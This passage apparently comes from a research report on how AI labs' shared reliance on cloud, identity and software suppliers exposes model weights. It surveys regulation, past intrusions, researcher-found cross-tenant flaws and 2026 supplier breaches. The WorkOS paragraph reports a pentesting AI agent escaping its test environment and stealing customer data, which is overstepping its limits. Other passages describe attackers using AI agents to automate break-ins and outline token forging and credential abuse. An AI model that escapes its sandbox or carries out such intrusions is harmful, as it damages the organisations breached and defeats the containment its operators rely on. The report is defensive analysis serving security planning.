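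Outages are also a poor guide to how often intrusions happen. Customers notice an outage within minutes, so a tracker can count 62 of them, but a count of intrusions would include only the detected ones. Geer wrote that the main goal of security engineering is "no silent failure", because nobody can limit damage they don't know about.

### Supervisors for critical vendors

Regulators have responded to shared dependence mainly in finance, where the failure of one technology company could stop several banks from making payments. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate technology companies as critical. The authorities consider how much a large failure at a company would disrupt financial services, how many important institutions rely on it, and how easily those institutions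 could switch to another supplier.

The authorities named the first 19 companies on 18 November 2025. The list included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data-centre operators and telecommunications companies. Cloudflare, which was not on the list, had its largest outage of the year the same day.

One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each critical company. The authority can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the company refuses to cooperate, the authority can fine it up to one percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, tell banks to stop using the company.

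Britain has a similar arrangement under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which lets the Treasury designate a supplier if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England and two other regulators then set standards for that supplier. Their rules, in force since January 2025, require designated companies to test how they would cope with severe disruption and to report serious incidents. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a House of Commons committee urged it to start with the important AI and cloud providers.

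Both regimes grew out of concern for continuity of service, though they also cover the confidentiality of banks' data. A supervisor who found weak login controls at Amazon could therefore press for repairs that would help every tenant, including the AI labs. But these laws give supervisors no reason to ask how a cloud company protects model weights, or how many labs would lose them in one intrusion. If banks came to rely heavily on a lab's models, the lab might itself become a critical supplier. Supervisors would then care mainly about whether its service kept running and whether its customers' data was safe, and theft of the weights could affect neither.

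The most useful part for AI may be the registers that EU banks must keep of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind their most important services. The supervisors used these registers to choose the 19 companies. For finance, the registers come fairly close to the map of hidden dependencies that Ford wanted. A register of the labs' vendors would also need to record whether each vendor can access the weights in readable form or grant someone else access to them.

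## Intrusions into cloud and identity providers

The public record of intrusions is shorter than that of outages and has more gaps, because an intrusion can go undetected for months. But in the best-documented cases, investigators or vendors have published enough to show who broke in, how far they got into the vendor's systems, how many tenants they could have entered, how many they did, and what they took.

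### Forged tokens in the SolarWinds campaign

The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 hackers hid a back door in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds signed and distributed as usual between March and June. The US government later attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected update. The security firm FireEye found the back door in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools.

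The back door stayed dormant for up to two weeks and then reported the name of the network it was on. The hackers could pick their targets from these names, and they left most of the networks alone. In February 2021 the White House said they had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of the organisations that had installed the update.

At some of these victims, the hackers moved into the cloud by forging login tokens. Many organisations ran their own login server, and Microsoft's cloud accepted any token this server signed. An intruder with administrator rights on the server could copy its signing key and create a token in the name of any employee. The National Security Agency described the technique in an advisory that December. The hackers also added their own credentials to applications that already had permission to read an organisation's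 mail, so they could regain access.

The hackers got their wide reach through SolarWinds. Forging tokens did not extend that reach, because each organisation had its own signing key, which the hackers had to steal before they could forge its logins.

Two of the victims supplied cloud services. Microsoft found that the hackers had downloaded small parts of its source code, including some for Azure's identity systems, but found no sign that they had reached customers' data. The hackers also stole a certificate that Mimecast, an email security company, used to connect its products to customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. About a tenth of Mimecast's customers used that connection, and the company said that the hackers had targeted only a handful of them.

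### One signing key for every mailbox

In the 2023 thefts from Exchange Online, the attackers used the same key against every victim. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and believes it is based in China.

Microsoft has two login systems, one for personal accounts such as Outlook.com and one for organisations. Each has its own signing keys, which should not work in the other. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing the public keys for both systems in one place, to help programs that served both kinds of customer. A program that received a token now had to check both that the signature matched a published key and that the key belonged to the login system responsible for the account. Microsoft's standard code for verifying tokens did only the first check and left the second to the engineers who used it.

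Exchange Online's engineers switched to the combined list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the standard code did both checks. Storm-0558 could therefore use a stolen key for personal accounts to sign a token naming a government official, then open that official's mailbox. The same code controlled access to every organisation's mailboxes, so the key worked for all of them. Customers had not caused the fault and could not have fixed it.

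Microsoft had meant to retire the 2016 key in 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after the procedure caused a large outage, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. As a result, the key stayed valid for two more years.

The group read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The choice of victims suggests an interest in American policy towards China. The count of 22 is probably more reliable than most such counts, because Microsoft could search its own logs for tokens signed with the stolen key. The State Department detected the theft using logs that Microsoft at the time supplied only to customers on its more expensive plans.

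### Microsoft's own email

Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign. In late November 2023 they tried a few common passwords on many Microsoft accounts, a method called password spraying. This got them into an account without multi-factor authentication in an old test tenant. From there they moved into other environments, according to Huntress' *Password Spraying Attacks in Microsoft 365*.

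The old tenant held a test application that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. The hackers used it to create more applications and gave them the right to read any mailbox in Microsoft's own Exchange Online tenant. Microsoft discovered the hackers on 12 January 2024 and announced the breach a week later. The hackers had taken emails and attachments from a very small percentage of staff accounts, including those of senior executives and security and legal staff. At first they seemed to be looking for what Microsoft knew about them.

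In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. Some customers had sent Microsoft passwords or keys by email. In April the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies whose correspondence the group had taken to find and replace any exposed credentials.

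Microsoft found no evidence that the hackers had entered the systems it runs for customers, so they had no general access to tenants, unlike Storm-0558. Each customer's risk depended on what it had written to Microsoft. An AI lab exchanges a lot of email with its cloud provider's engineers, and a storage credential pasted into one message would be the kind of secret these hackers were collecting.

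### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run computer systems for smaller organisations. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly called SkyKick, backs up customers' Microsoft 365 mail, files and chats. According to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026), an administrator at each customer approves the backup application in Entra ID. This gives the application its own identity in that customer's tenant, where it can read and write data without anybody logging in. A single credential held by ConnectWise worked in every tenant that had approved the application.

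iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) reported that ConnectWise had not explained how that credential was stolen. On 15 October 2026, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the intruders used it to sign in to one customer after another, a few seconds apart and in a fixed order. Huntress, a security company that monitors many of these customers, interpreted this as a script working through a list.

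Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. ARTEX is an open-source program, written for authorised security tests, that uses AI agents to carry out a break-in with little human help.

With ConnectWise's stolen credentials, the group did not need to guess passwords, which it had earlier tried without success. From 10 to 14 October, it made more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026).

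Published figures for the size of the attack measure different things. Microsoft counted sign-in attempts at more than 2,250 tenants but did not say how many succeeded (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to 162 tenants, and later found attempts at almost 1,000 tenants that had succeeded at more than 300 of them. A successful sign-in does not prove that the intruders read or copied anything, and ConnectWise cannot see into its customers' tenants to find out.

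Microsoft's often-quoted rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute was the peak of the failed password guessing on 11 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. For the stolen credentials, the article reports more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, or a little over 50 a minute, which is still much faster than a person could manage.

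In some tenants the agents also changed accounts, groups and administrator roles. In the worst case Huntress had seen, a second ConnectWise application made itself a global administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. Within about five minutes it had added credentials to two other trusted applications, one of them Huntress's own security product. The new credentials were valid until 2028, so they would have kept working after ConnectWise cancelled its own. Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications take administrator roles in about 50 other organisations, but this activity looked like ConnectWise's normal automation.

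Huntress recorded a separate wave of attempts against 16 tenants in national security, trade and similar fields. These failed because most of the organisations did not use ConnectWise, so the credential had no rights in their tenants. Storm-0558 did not face this limit, because its victims only had to be Microsoft customers.

ConnectWise cancelled the credential, shut down Cloud Backup and two related services, and brought the backup service back on 28 October, according to Kovar's *ConnectWise CTO* (2026). The company found no sign that anyone had touched the stored backups, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) describes as encrypted and isolated. The intruders apparently did not need the backups, since the credential gave them access to the live mailboxes and files.

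### Other vendors with access to customers' tenants

In an earlier case, CISA warned in May 2025 that intruders might have obtained the secrets that Commvault, another backup company, used to reach its customers' Microsoft 365 tenants. CISA suspected a larger campaign against software companies whose cloud applications had default settings and high privileges, according to HS Today's *CISA Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s Cloud Application*.

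In March 2025 a hacker offered for sale about six million records, claiming that they came from login servers in Oracle's cloud and that more than 140,000 tenants were affected. Oracle, one of OpenAI's suppliers of computing power, denied that anyone had breached its cloud, and later told customers that a hacker had taken user names from two obsolete servers outside its current system. No one has shown that the records gave access to any tenant's account. The Atlantic Council cites Oracle's communications as an example of how companies can avoid openness when no rule requires it.

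WorkOS, which sells login software to software companies, including AI developers, confirmed a breach in the autumn of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), a researcher was testing ARTEX, a pentesting agent, when it escaped from its test environment and broke into a sales application at WorkOS. The application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers. The agent took customer data, which the researcher deleted. WorkOS was slow to notice, but there is no sign the agent got near the systems that handle logins.

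No intrusion into the core systems of Amazon, Google or Microsoft comparable to the one in 2023 had become public by early December 2026. Microsoft said Storm-0940 had not exploited any weakness in Microsoft's systems. But attackers have taken an interest in smaller companies with access to many customers. Help Net Security reports that the security company Wiz has since seen Storm-0940 target other software and IT vendors to reach their customers' data.

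### Tenants within reach and tenants attacked

| Case | Attributed to | How far into the vendor | Within reach | Attacked | Taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Russia's SVR | Control of software updates | Fewer than 18,000 organisations | About 100 companies and nine US agencies | Mail, files, source code, credentials |
| Exchange Online, 2023 | Storm-0558, China | One signing key | Almost any Exchange Online account | 22 organisations, more than 500 people | Mail |
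| Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–24 | Midnight Blizzard, the SVR | Staff mailboxes, then some source code | Microsoft itself, and customers who had emailed it secrets | A small share of staff mailboxes | Mail, credentials, source code |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Storm-0940, China-aligned | Credentials of several applications | Every tenant that had approved them | Attempts at more than 2,250 tenants, at least 162 confirmed entries | Not established |

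In the first two cases, the intruders attacked a tiny fraction of the tenants they could have entered. Something similar happened on a smaller scale at Okta, an identity provider. Intruders entered two customers' tenants through a support contractor in 2022 and hijacked five customers' sessions through Okta's support system in 2023.

Intruders who want to stay hidden have good reason to choose few victims, because each additional victim might discover them. The SolarWinds hackers went undetected for about nine months after the first malicious update, until FireEye, one of their chosen victims, discovered them. Storm-0558 had been reading mail for about a month when the State Department noticed. Storm-0940 tried to access thousands of tenants and lost its access within days.

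Labour is the other likely reason. Someone has to look through each victim's accounts, decide what is worth stealing and copy it out, and AI agents may greatly reduce this work. CrowdStrike found that VAPOR PANDA, another group it links to China, had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human making the main decisions. According to Help Net Security, CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had got inside and continued its work at only nine of them. Attackers can now easily target many organisations, but the later stages still seem to limit how many they succeed against.

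The small fractions of customers affected are a poor guide to the risk for a frontier lab, because intruders choose tenants by value. A lab would be very unlikely to be among 22 organisations picked at random from all Microsoft's business customers, but an intruder who wanted model weights would have only a few tenants worth entering.

The earlier four-lab model gave a shared provider a 2 percent yearly chance of being breached and assumed that a breach always exposes all four labs. If the intruder instead goes after each lab independently with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that all four are exposed in a year is 0.02 × 0.9⁴, or 1.3 percent. At 50 percent it is 0.13 percent, which is still thousands of times the figure for four separate and independent providers. The true probability depends on what the intruder wants, and a spy service looking for diplomatic mail might ignore every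 lab.

### From mail to storage, keys and chips

Mail is easier to steal than model weights, partly because it is much smaller. The 60,000 messages stolen from the State Department would total six gigabytes at a generous 100 kilobytes each, while a two-terabyte model is more than 300 times as large.

The tokens forged in 2020 could probably have opened cloud storage as well, because they could name any employee, including a cloud administrator, and carried that person's rights. This would have worked for one organisation at a time. Requiring several people to approve each access to a lab's weights, as OpenAI described, would have been a further obstacle.

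Wiz and Microsoft disagreed about how much access the 2023 key could have given. Wiz argued in July 2023 that it could have been used to forge tokens for many applications besides mail, including SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and customers' own programs that let people log in with a Microsoft account. Microsoft called much of this speculative and said it had seen the key used only for mail. Wiz's list consisted mainly of places where people keep documents and messages, and did not show that the key would have opened Azure's bulk storage or its key management service, where a lab would probably keep its weights and decryption keys. A flaw that a researcher found in Entra ID in 2025 would have given much broader control, though nobody is known to have used it in an attack.

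ConnectWise's backup application had rights to mail, files and user directories, which would not by themselves open a storage account in Azure. But a global administrator can take control of access to all the organisation's Azure subscriptions, and from there to storage and key services. An intruder could therefore start with an application that somebody approved years ago to back up office mail and end up with the rights to read research data. Nobody has reported that Storm-0940 took this last step. A lab can block this route by keeping its research systems in a tenant where no such application has any rights.

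Attackers have used stolen identities to get into individual customers' storage and key services. Microsoft (2026) described how a group called Storm-2949 compromised an organisation's identities, then took data from its Microsoft 365 applications, file-hosting services and Azure production systems. In another campaign, attackers used ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for credentials that people had published by mistake. They used these to enter Azure tenants and steal storage keys, access keys for AI services, and secrets from Key Vault, Microsoft's key management service. According to Help Net Security, one agent went from the search to the theft in five minutes.

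These attackers used identities that the victims had failed to protect. They had no access to Microsoft's own systems, but an intruder who did, and who could create such identities, would presumably have got as far. Encryption would help only if the intruder's identity lacked permission to use the decryption key.

None of the intruders in the table is known to have reached the memory of the chips that run a model. Doing so requires control of the machine itself, which tokens for mail or storage do not provide. Intruders came closer at an AI company in October 2026.

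### Model weights

As of early December 2026, no intruder is publicly known to have taken a frontier lab's model weights by breaking into a cloud or identity provider. The known weight leaks, of Meta's model in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024, began with people who had received a copy legitimately.

The closest case is Fireworks AI, which runs and customises AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Most of the models it offers are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Intruders breached it twice in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks discovered the first intrusion on 6 October, and investigators blamed a well-known criminal group seeking money.

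The second began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider, which Fireworks did not name, that hosted its research and development machines. The next day the intruders went through the provider to run their own program on those machines. They took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. People worry that intruders could reach the frontier labs the same way, by breaking into a provider and from there gaining control of a lab's machines. An intruder who can run programs on a machine may also be able to read what other programs there have loaded into memory.

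Reports differ on whether the intruders took models. Inc. Russia, citing Fireworks' statement about the second breach, lists model weights among the exposed data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that the intruders in the first breach reached customers' partly finished AI models. Greig mentions neither the weights nor the unfinished models. Copies of open-weight models would be worth nothing to a thief, but a customer's customised version could be valuable. None of these reports lists a frontier lab's model among the losses or mentions whether the intruders reached the provider's other customers.

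The lack of a known theft from a lab is only moderately reassuring, because an intelligence service could run a stolen model privately for years. The Cyber Safety Review Board established much of what outsiders know about the 2023 intrusion. The US government dissolved the board in early 2025, according to the Atlantic Council, so nobody has had the same task for the Oracle or ConnectWise cases.

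According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that outside security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, but the groups behind the four intrusions in the table worked for states or in line with their interests, so the assessments do not rule out theft. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not confirm its account, which described the labs' exposure and did not report any theft.

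## Flaws that researchers found in cloud platforms

The known intruders at cloud and identity vendors took mostly mail and credentials, but security researchers have found flaws that would have let an attacker take much more. A researcher typically tests a flaw on their own accounts, reports it privately to the provider, often for a reward, and publishes the details once it is fixed. This work shows how far an attacker could have gone, but the researcher usually can't tell whether anyone had already used the flaw.

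Some of these flaws were in a system that one provider runs for all its customers, such as its control plane. Others were in a component that many providers install, such as the software that connects programs to Nvidia's chips.

### Administrator rights in almost any tenant

In July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that a token from his own test tenant also worked in other tenants. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) traces this to an old Entra ID programming interface that did not check which tenant the token came from. He could have acted as any user, including a global administrator, in almost any organisation that uses Entra ID.

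The Storm-0558 hackers of 2023 also benefited from a missing check, but they needed a stolen signing key, and Microsoft saw them use it only to access email. Mollema could have reached Azure as well as email without a stolen key. At a lab that stored its weights in Azure and managed staff accounts through Entra ID, as OpenAI did in 2024, an intruder posing as a global administrator might have opened the storage without the approvals that OpenAI's own system required.

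Customers could have done little to stop or notice this. Their rules about where and how people may log in did not apply to these tokens. Neither requesting the tokens nor reading a customer's directory through the old interface left a log. Changes would have left entries in the customer's audit log, but most people would have taken them for an administrator's normal work. Many organisations also have guest accounts for outsiders, which an intruder could have used to move from tenant to tenant. Mollema, who tested the steps only in his own tenant, estimated that an attacker could have gathered within minutes the information needed to break into most of the world's tenants.

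He reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft repaired it worldwide on 17 July. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but customers had no logs of their own to check this. On 4 September the company published a security note, which the technology news site The Stack called "bare-bones". The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-55241 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software flaws.

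Microsoft runs separate clouds for some governments, with their own signing keys. Mollema thought the flaw probably would not have let him cross into them from the ordinary cloud, but he had no account in the government clouds to test this. If he is right, separate signing keys would have contained even a flaw this broad.

### Two ways into Cosmos DB

Cosmos DB is an Azure database service that thousands of companies rent and that Microsoft uses for its own products. In August 2021 Sagi Tzadik and Nir Ohfeld of Wiz found a flaw in one of its features. The flaw gave them unrestricted access to the databases of several thousand customers, according to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*.

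Researchers reported a flaw in the Jupyter Notebook feature of Azure Cosmos DB to Microsoft on 12 August 2021. According to Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021), the company blocked it immediately and found that nobody had used it to reach customers' data. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) dated the repair to 14 August and noted that the researchers had suggested the databases' access keys might have leaked earlier. Microsoft told customers to replace their keys if the researchers' tests might have exposed them. If an earlier intruder had copied other customers' keys, the copies would have kept working.

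Wiz reported a worse flaw in the same service on 20 November 2025. Its report, *CosmosEscape*, describes a single secret key that an attacker could have used to obtain the access key of any Cosmos DB account in any region. The secret key also gave access to a directory of accounts searchable by organisation. An attacker could therefore have looked up a chosen company and read or changed its databases, including those it had cut off from the public internet.

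A lab probably wouldn't keep terabytes of model weights in a database service like this, so it would more likely have lost account records or conversations. The more serious risk to the weights came from Microsoft's own products, because Entra ID stores data in Cosmos DB and Wiz thought Microsoft's internal databases were potentially open too. But Wiz did not report trying to change anything in them, and nobody has shown publicly that an intruder could have used the secret to forge logins or add permissions.

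Microsoft closed the entry point within two days but did not finish removing the key from a service that depended on it until July 2026. During those eight months, anyone who found another way into the same part of the service might have reached the same key. Microsoft searched its access logs and found only the researchers' activity. InfoQ's *Wiz Discloses CosmosEscape, and Practitioners Debate What Customers Could Have Done* (2026) notes that neither Microsoft nor Wiz has disclosed when the flaw first appeared or what period the logs covered. If the flaw was several years old and the logs went back one year, the search would have missed any earlier misuse.

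Claims Journal's *Cyber Firm Wiz Says Flaw Could Have Led to Mass Exposure* (2026) notes that Wiz belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company and a competitor of Microsoft. Wiz therefore has some interest in making Azure look bad, but Microsoft did not dispute the flaw. Two specialists at other security companies also considered it critical, according to a Reuters story relayed by the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

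### Repairs that left the design in place

Azure's API Connections let a customer's automated tasks use other services, such as a database or Salesforce, with credentials that Azure holds. In April 2025 Haakon Gulbrandsrud of the Norwegian firm Binary Security disclosed a flaw that let someone with one such connection take over other customers' connections. Microsoft then blocked the kind of request he had used. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, warned in an advisory that attackers might find ways around the block.

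Gulbrandsrud (2026) found ways around Microsoft's defences. *Azure's Weakest Link* describes five more flaws with the same effect, for which he received $200,000 in total. He blamed the design, in which all customers' connections pass through shared machinery and only checks on incoming requests keep them apart.

The connections could reach Azure's Key Vault, where a lab might keep the keys that decrypt its weights. An attacker would have reached only the services that a customer had connected, so these flaws would not have exposed the vault of a lab that had never connected it. The attacker would have had whatever rights the customer had given the connection, and Gulbrandsrud guessed that few customers limit those rights.

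### Google, Amazon and Cloudflare

Most of the best-known cases involve Azure, which may reflect where researchers look and what other providers publish as much as the quality of Microsoft's software. Google has had serious flaws of the same kind. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* (2026) describes one in a Google service for developing AI models. An attacker could have taken over any Google Cloud user's account with minimal interaction from the victim. At a lab that rents from Google, the victim might be a researcher with access to unreleased models.

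Researchers found two more flaws in Apigee, Google's service for managing connections between programs. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* reports that an attacker could have read files in other customers' Cloud Storage, the kind of service where a lab would probably keep its weights. The attacker would have gained access through the accounts of Apigee's analytics system, and so could presumably have read only the files that those accounts could read. Omer Amiad of Focal Security found the other flaw, which let an attacker read and write other customers' data. Amiad says it received a CVE number.

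In September 2026, researchers at Accomplish found that customers of Cloudflare's container service could read up to 60 kilobytes of data that an earlier customer had left on a shared disk. Customers use the affected services to run code for AI agents, among other things. Cloudflare fixed the flaw and found no evidence of abuse, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare Containers vulnerability allowed data leakage*.

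In January 2022 the security company Orca disclosed a similar flaw in AWS Glue, Amazon's service for preparing data, that could have exposed other customers' data. Amazon reported that it had checked its logs back to the service's launch and found only the researchers' activity. A search that goes back to launch is much better evidence that nobody else exploited the flaw than a search of unstated length.

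### A flaw that attackers found first

Attackers were already using a flaw in Azure API Management when Microsoft learned of it in November 2026. Organisations use this service to check and direct requests to their own programs, and it often stores the credentials for those programs. According to *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Norwegian energy company Equinor detected an attack on 17 November and played a key role in identifying the flaw. Microsoft identified the problem on 18 November and closed it the next day. A customer had also been the first to notice the 2023 mail thefts.

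The flaw affected only the older "Classic" versions of Azure API Management. The customers most at risk had not followed Microsoft's advice on network settings or had stored secrets in the service instead of in Key Vault, according to Help Net Security's *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (2026). Microsoft warned these customers that someone might have taken their credentials, including those their applications use with identity providers. Norway's National Security Authority advised all users of the service to assume their secrets were compromised and replace them, because Microsoft's fix did not cancel credentials that attackers already had.

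Equinor found no indication that anyone had stolen or altered its data. Microsoft did not disclose how many customers might have been exposed, and the Norwegian authorities did not know how long attackers had been using the flaw. No public evidence suggests that the attackers got into Microsoft's core systems or that they were interested in AI labs.

### Components that rival clouds share

PostgreSQL is a free database program that many cloud companies offer as a service. Each company modifies it so that customers can manage their own databases without controlling the machine it runs on. In 2022 Wiz reported that several providers had made similar mistakes in these changes. The flaw in Microsoft's Azure could have given one customer access to others' databases. Microsoft fixed it early that year and reported no abuse. Wiz apparently did not reach other customers' data at Google. The Atlantic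 Council cites this research to support its warning about similar flaws in rival clouds.

The clearest case for AI labs is CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit. Isolated programs called containers use the toolkit, and a malicious one could have broken out and taken control of the whole machine, including other customers' data and models. Wiz demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May 2025, and Nvidia released a fixed version in July. The Atlantic Council discusses the flaw as a warning but mentions no attack that used it.

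Rival clouds also use many of the same processors. SecurityWeek reported that academics had combined known processor weaknesses to read data from other virtual machines on the same physical machine. They obtained a web server's private encryption key at Google, but extra defences at Amazon limited them to harmless data about the host. They worked on machines reserved for their tests, according to CyberScoop, so they put no other customer at risk. Google paid them $151,515, its cloud programme's highest reward at the time.

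### What a second cloud protects against

If four labs use four different providers, a flaw in one provider's control plane exposes one lab. The Entra ID flaw, for example, would not have exposed weights that a lab kept only at Google, unless the lab's staff also logged in to Google's cloud through Entra ID. If a single lab keeps full copies of its weights with several providers, a flaw in any of them can expose the weights, unless the lab splits the decryption key for its backups among the providers.

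Neither arrangement protects the labs from a flaw in a component that all the providers use. An attacker who knew of the Nvidia flaw before the fix could have tried it at every cloud that used the toolkit. Splitting a decryption key would not have helped, because it protects only stored copies.

Flaws in components that many operators run themselves also take longer to repair. Microsoft repaired Entra ID for all its customers in three days, but Nvidia could only publish a new version of its toolkit, which each operator then had to install. The Slammer worm of 2003 spread because many operators had not installed a fix that was already available.

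However, an attacker who knows of a flaw in a shared component still needs a way to reach the machines that use it. To use the Nvidia flaw against a lab, the attacker would have had to get a malicious container onto one of the lab's machines, and repeat this at each provider. That would be difficult if the lab rented whole machines for its largest models, as frontier labs probably do. By contrast, Mollema could have reached a lab's tenant from his own. The processor research shows that the same weakness can have very different consequences at two clouds, so a second provider may offer some protection even if it uses the same hardware.

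### How often attackers might get there first

| Flaw | Finder | Within reach | Time to repair | Known abuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmos DB, 2021 | Wiz | Databases of several thousand customers | 2 days or less | None |
| Entra ID, 2025 | Mollema | Almost every tenant | 3 days | None |
| Nvidia Container Toolkit, 2025 | Wiz | Other customers' programs on the same machine | About 2 months, plus each operator's update | None reported |
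| Cosmos DB, 2025 | Wiz | Every database in the service | 2 days to block, about 8 months to remove the key | None |
| Azure API Connections, 2025–26 | Gulbrandsrud | Services that customers had connected | Quick block for the first flaw, then five more flaws | Not known |
| Azure API Management, 2026 | Attackers, then Equinor | Credentials of an undisclosed number of customers | 1 day after Microsoft identified it | Yes |

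These cases prove that the separation between tenants can fail, at more than one provider and sometimes for every customer at once. They are weaker evidence of how often thieves get through it. People searching for flaws found most of these, and the providers usually blocked each flaw within days of the report. But a flaw may have existed for years before anyone reported it.

If researchers find such a flaw before attackers do nine times out of ten, the chance that attackers find at least one of ten flaws first is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Nobody knows the real rate. Attackers who find a flaw first and stay quiet do not appear in the record, so the share of flaws with no known abuse probably overstates the share that were never abused.

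AI is making flaws easier to find. Wiz used an early version of its AI research tool on Cosmos DB. Microsoft published at least 1,000 new flaws in each of the three months to November 2026, a pace that Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) attributes to AI. Attackers were already exploiting only one of the 1,093 flaws published in November. These counts cover all of Microsoft's products, so they are a poor guide to flaws in its cloud. Attackers also have access to the same AI tools.

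### Why outsiders cannot count these flaws

A cloud provider can repair its own service without telling anyone, because customers have nothing to install. The CVE numbers that Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 go only to flaws that the company itself considers critical. The Entra ID flaw received a number, but the 2025 Cosmos DB flaw did not, although Wiz called it critical. According to InfoQ, Microsoft also published no advisory of its own about the Cosmos DB flaw.

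CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a list warning of flaws that attackers are known to have used, but a flaw without a CVE number cannot go on it. In March 2026 the list had 1,551 entries, compared with 339,010 in the main US database of flaws. The Azure API Management flaw did receive a number, and CISA added it to the list, according to KBY Technologies' *Azure API Management CVE-2026-139934 Added to CISA's Exploited List* (2026).

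Providers also decide what counts as a flaw. The security company Praetorian reported a problem with the sign-up process for Azure API Management's portals for outside developers that could give strangers access to sensitive data. Microsoft's final answer after two submissions was "By design," so a count of the flaws Microsoft acknowledged would omit this one. Praetorian then found more than 25,000 of these portals on the open internet and estimated that 97.9 percent still accepted sign-ups.

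Volunteers and companies have set up a public database of cloud flaws, which Wiz supports, but they cannot require cloud providers to contribute. Google paid about $3.6 million in one year in rewards for reports of cloud flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. No law requires Google to publish those flaws.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government dissolved in early 2025, had recommended that cloud providers disclose flaws even when customers have nothing to fix. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to bring the board back with enough staff and the power to demand documents. It also wants the White House's cyber office to set up a shared record of cloud flaws that prioritizes those present at several hyperscalers.

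## Supplier incidents that touched several AI developers

Researchers' findings suggest how far an intruder could get inside a large cloud company. In 2026, intruders broke into several smaller suppliers that AI developers share, including a free software project, a login company and a service that runs other companies' models. These incidents are the AI industry's most direct evidence of how one supplier's failure reaches several customers, although many of the affected companies were not frontier labs.

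### The TanStack packages

TanStack is a collection of free tools for building websites and applications. Programmers download its packages more than 177 million times a week, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*. Programmers' computers usually fetch such packages automatically from public collections, chiefly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

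On 11 May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The group did not need a stolen password. Its code took over a machine while TanStack was building its software, so the malicious versions went out through TanStack's normal release process, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains. The SolarWinds hackers also hid their back door in a genuine update. TeamPCP's malware collected programmers' passwords and cloud credentials and spread by itself. Attackers compromised more than 170 packages from various publishers that day.

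The malware in the TanStack attack infected two OpenAI employees' computers and took a small number of credentials from some of the code repositories those employees could open, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that anyone had used the credentials, or had reached customer data, production systems or intellectual property. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which a thief could have used to try to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps.

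OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have prevented the infection, but they had not reached these two computers. One setting delays installing a package until it has been public for some time, which gives others a chance to discover whether it is malicious but can also delay an urgent fix.

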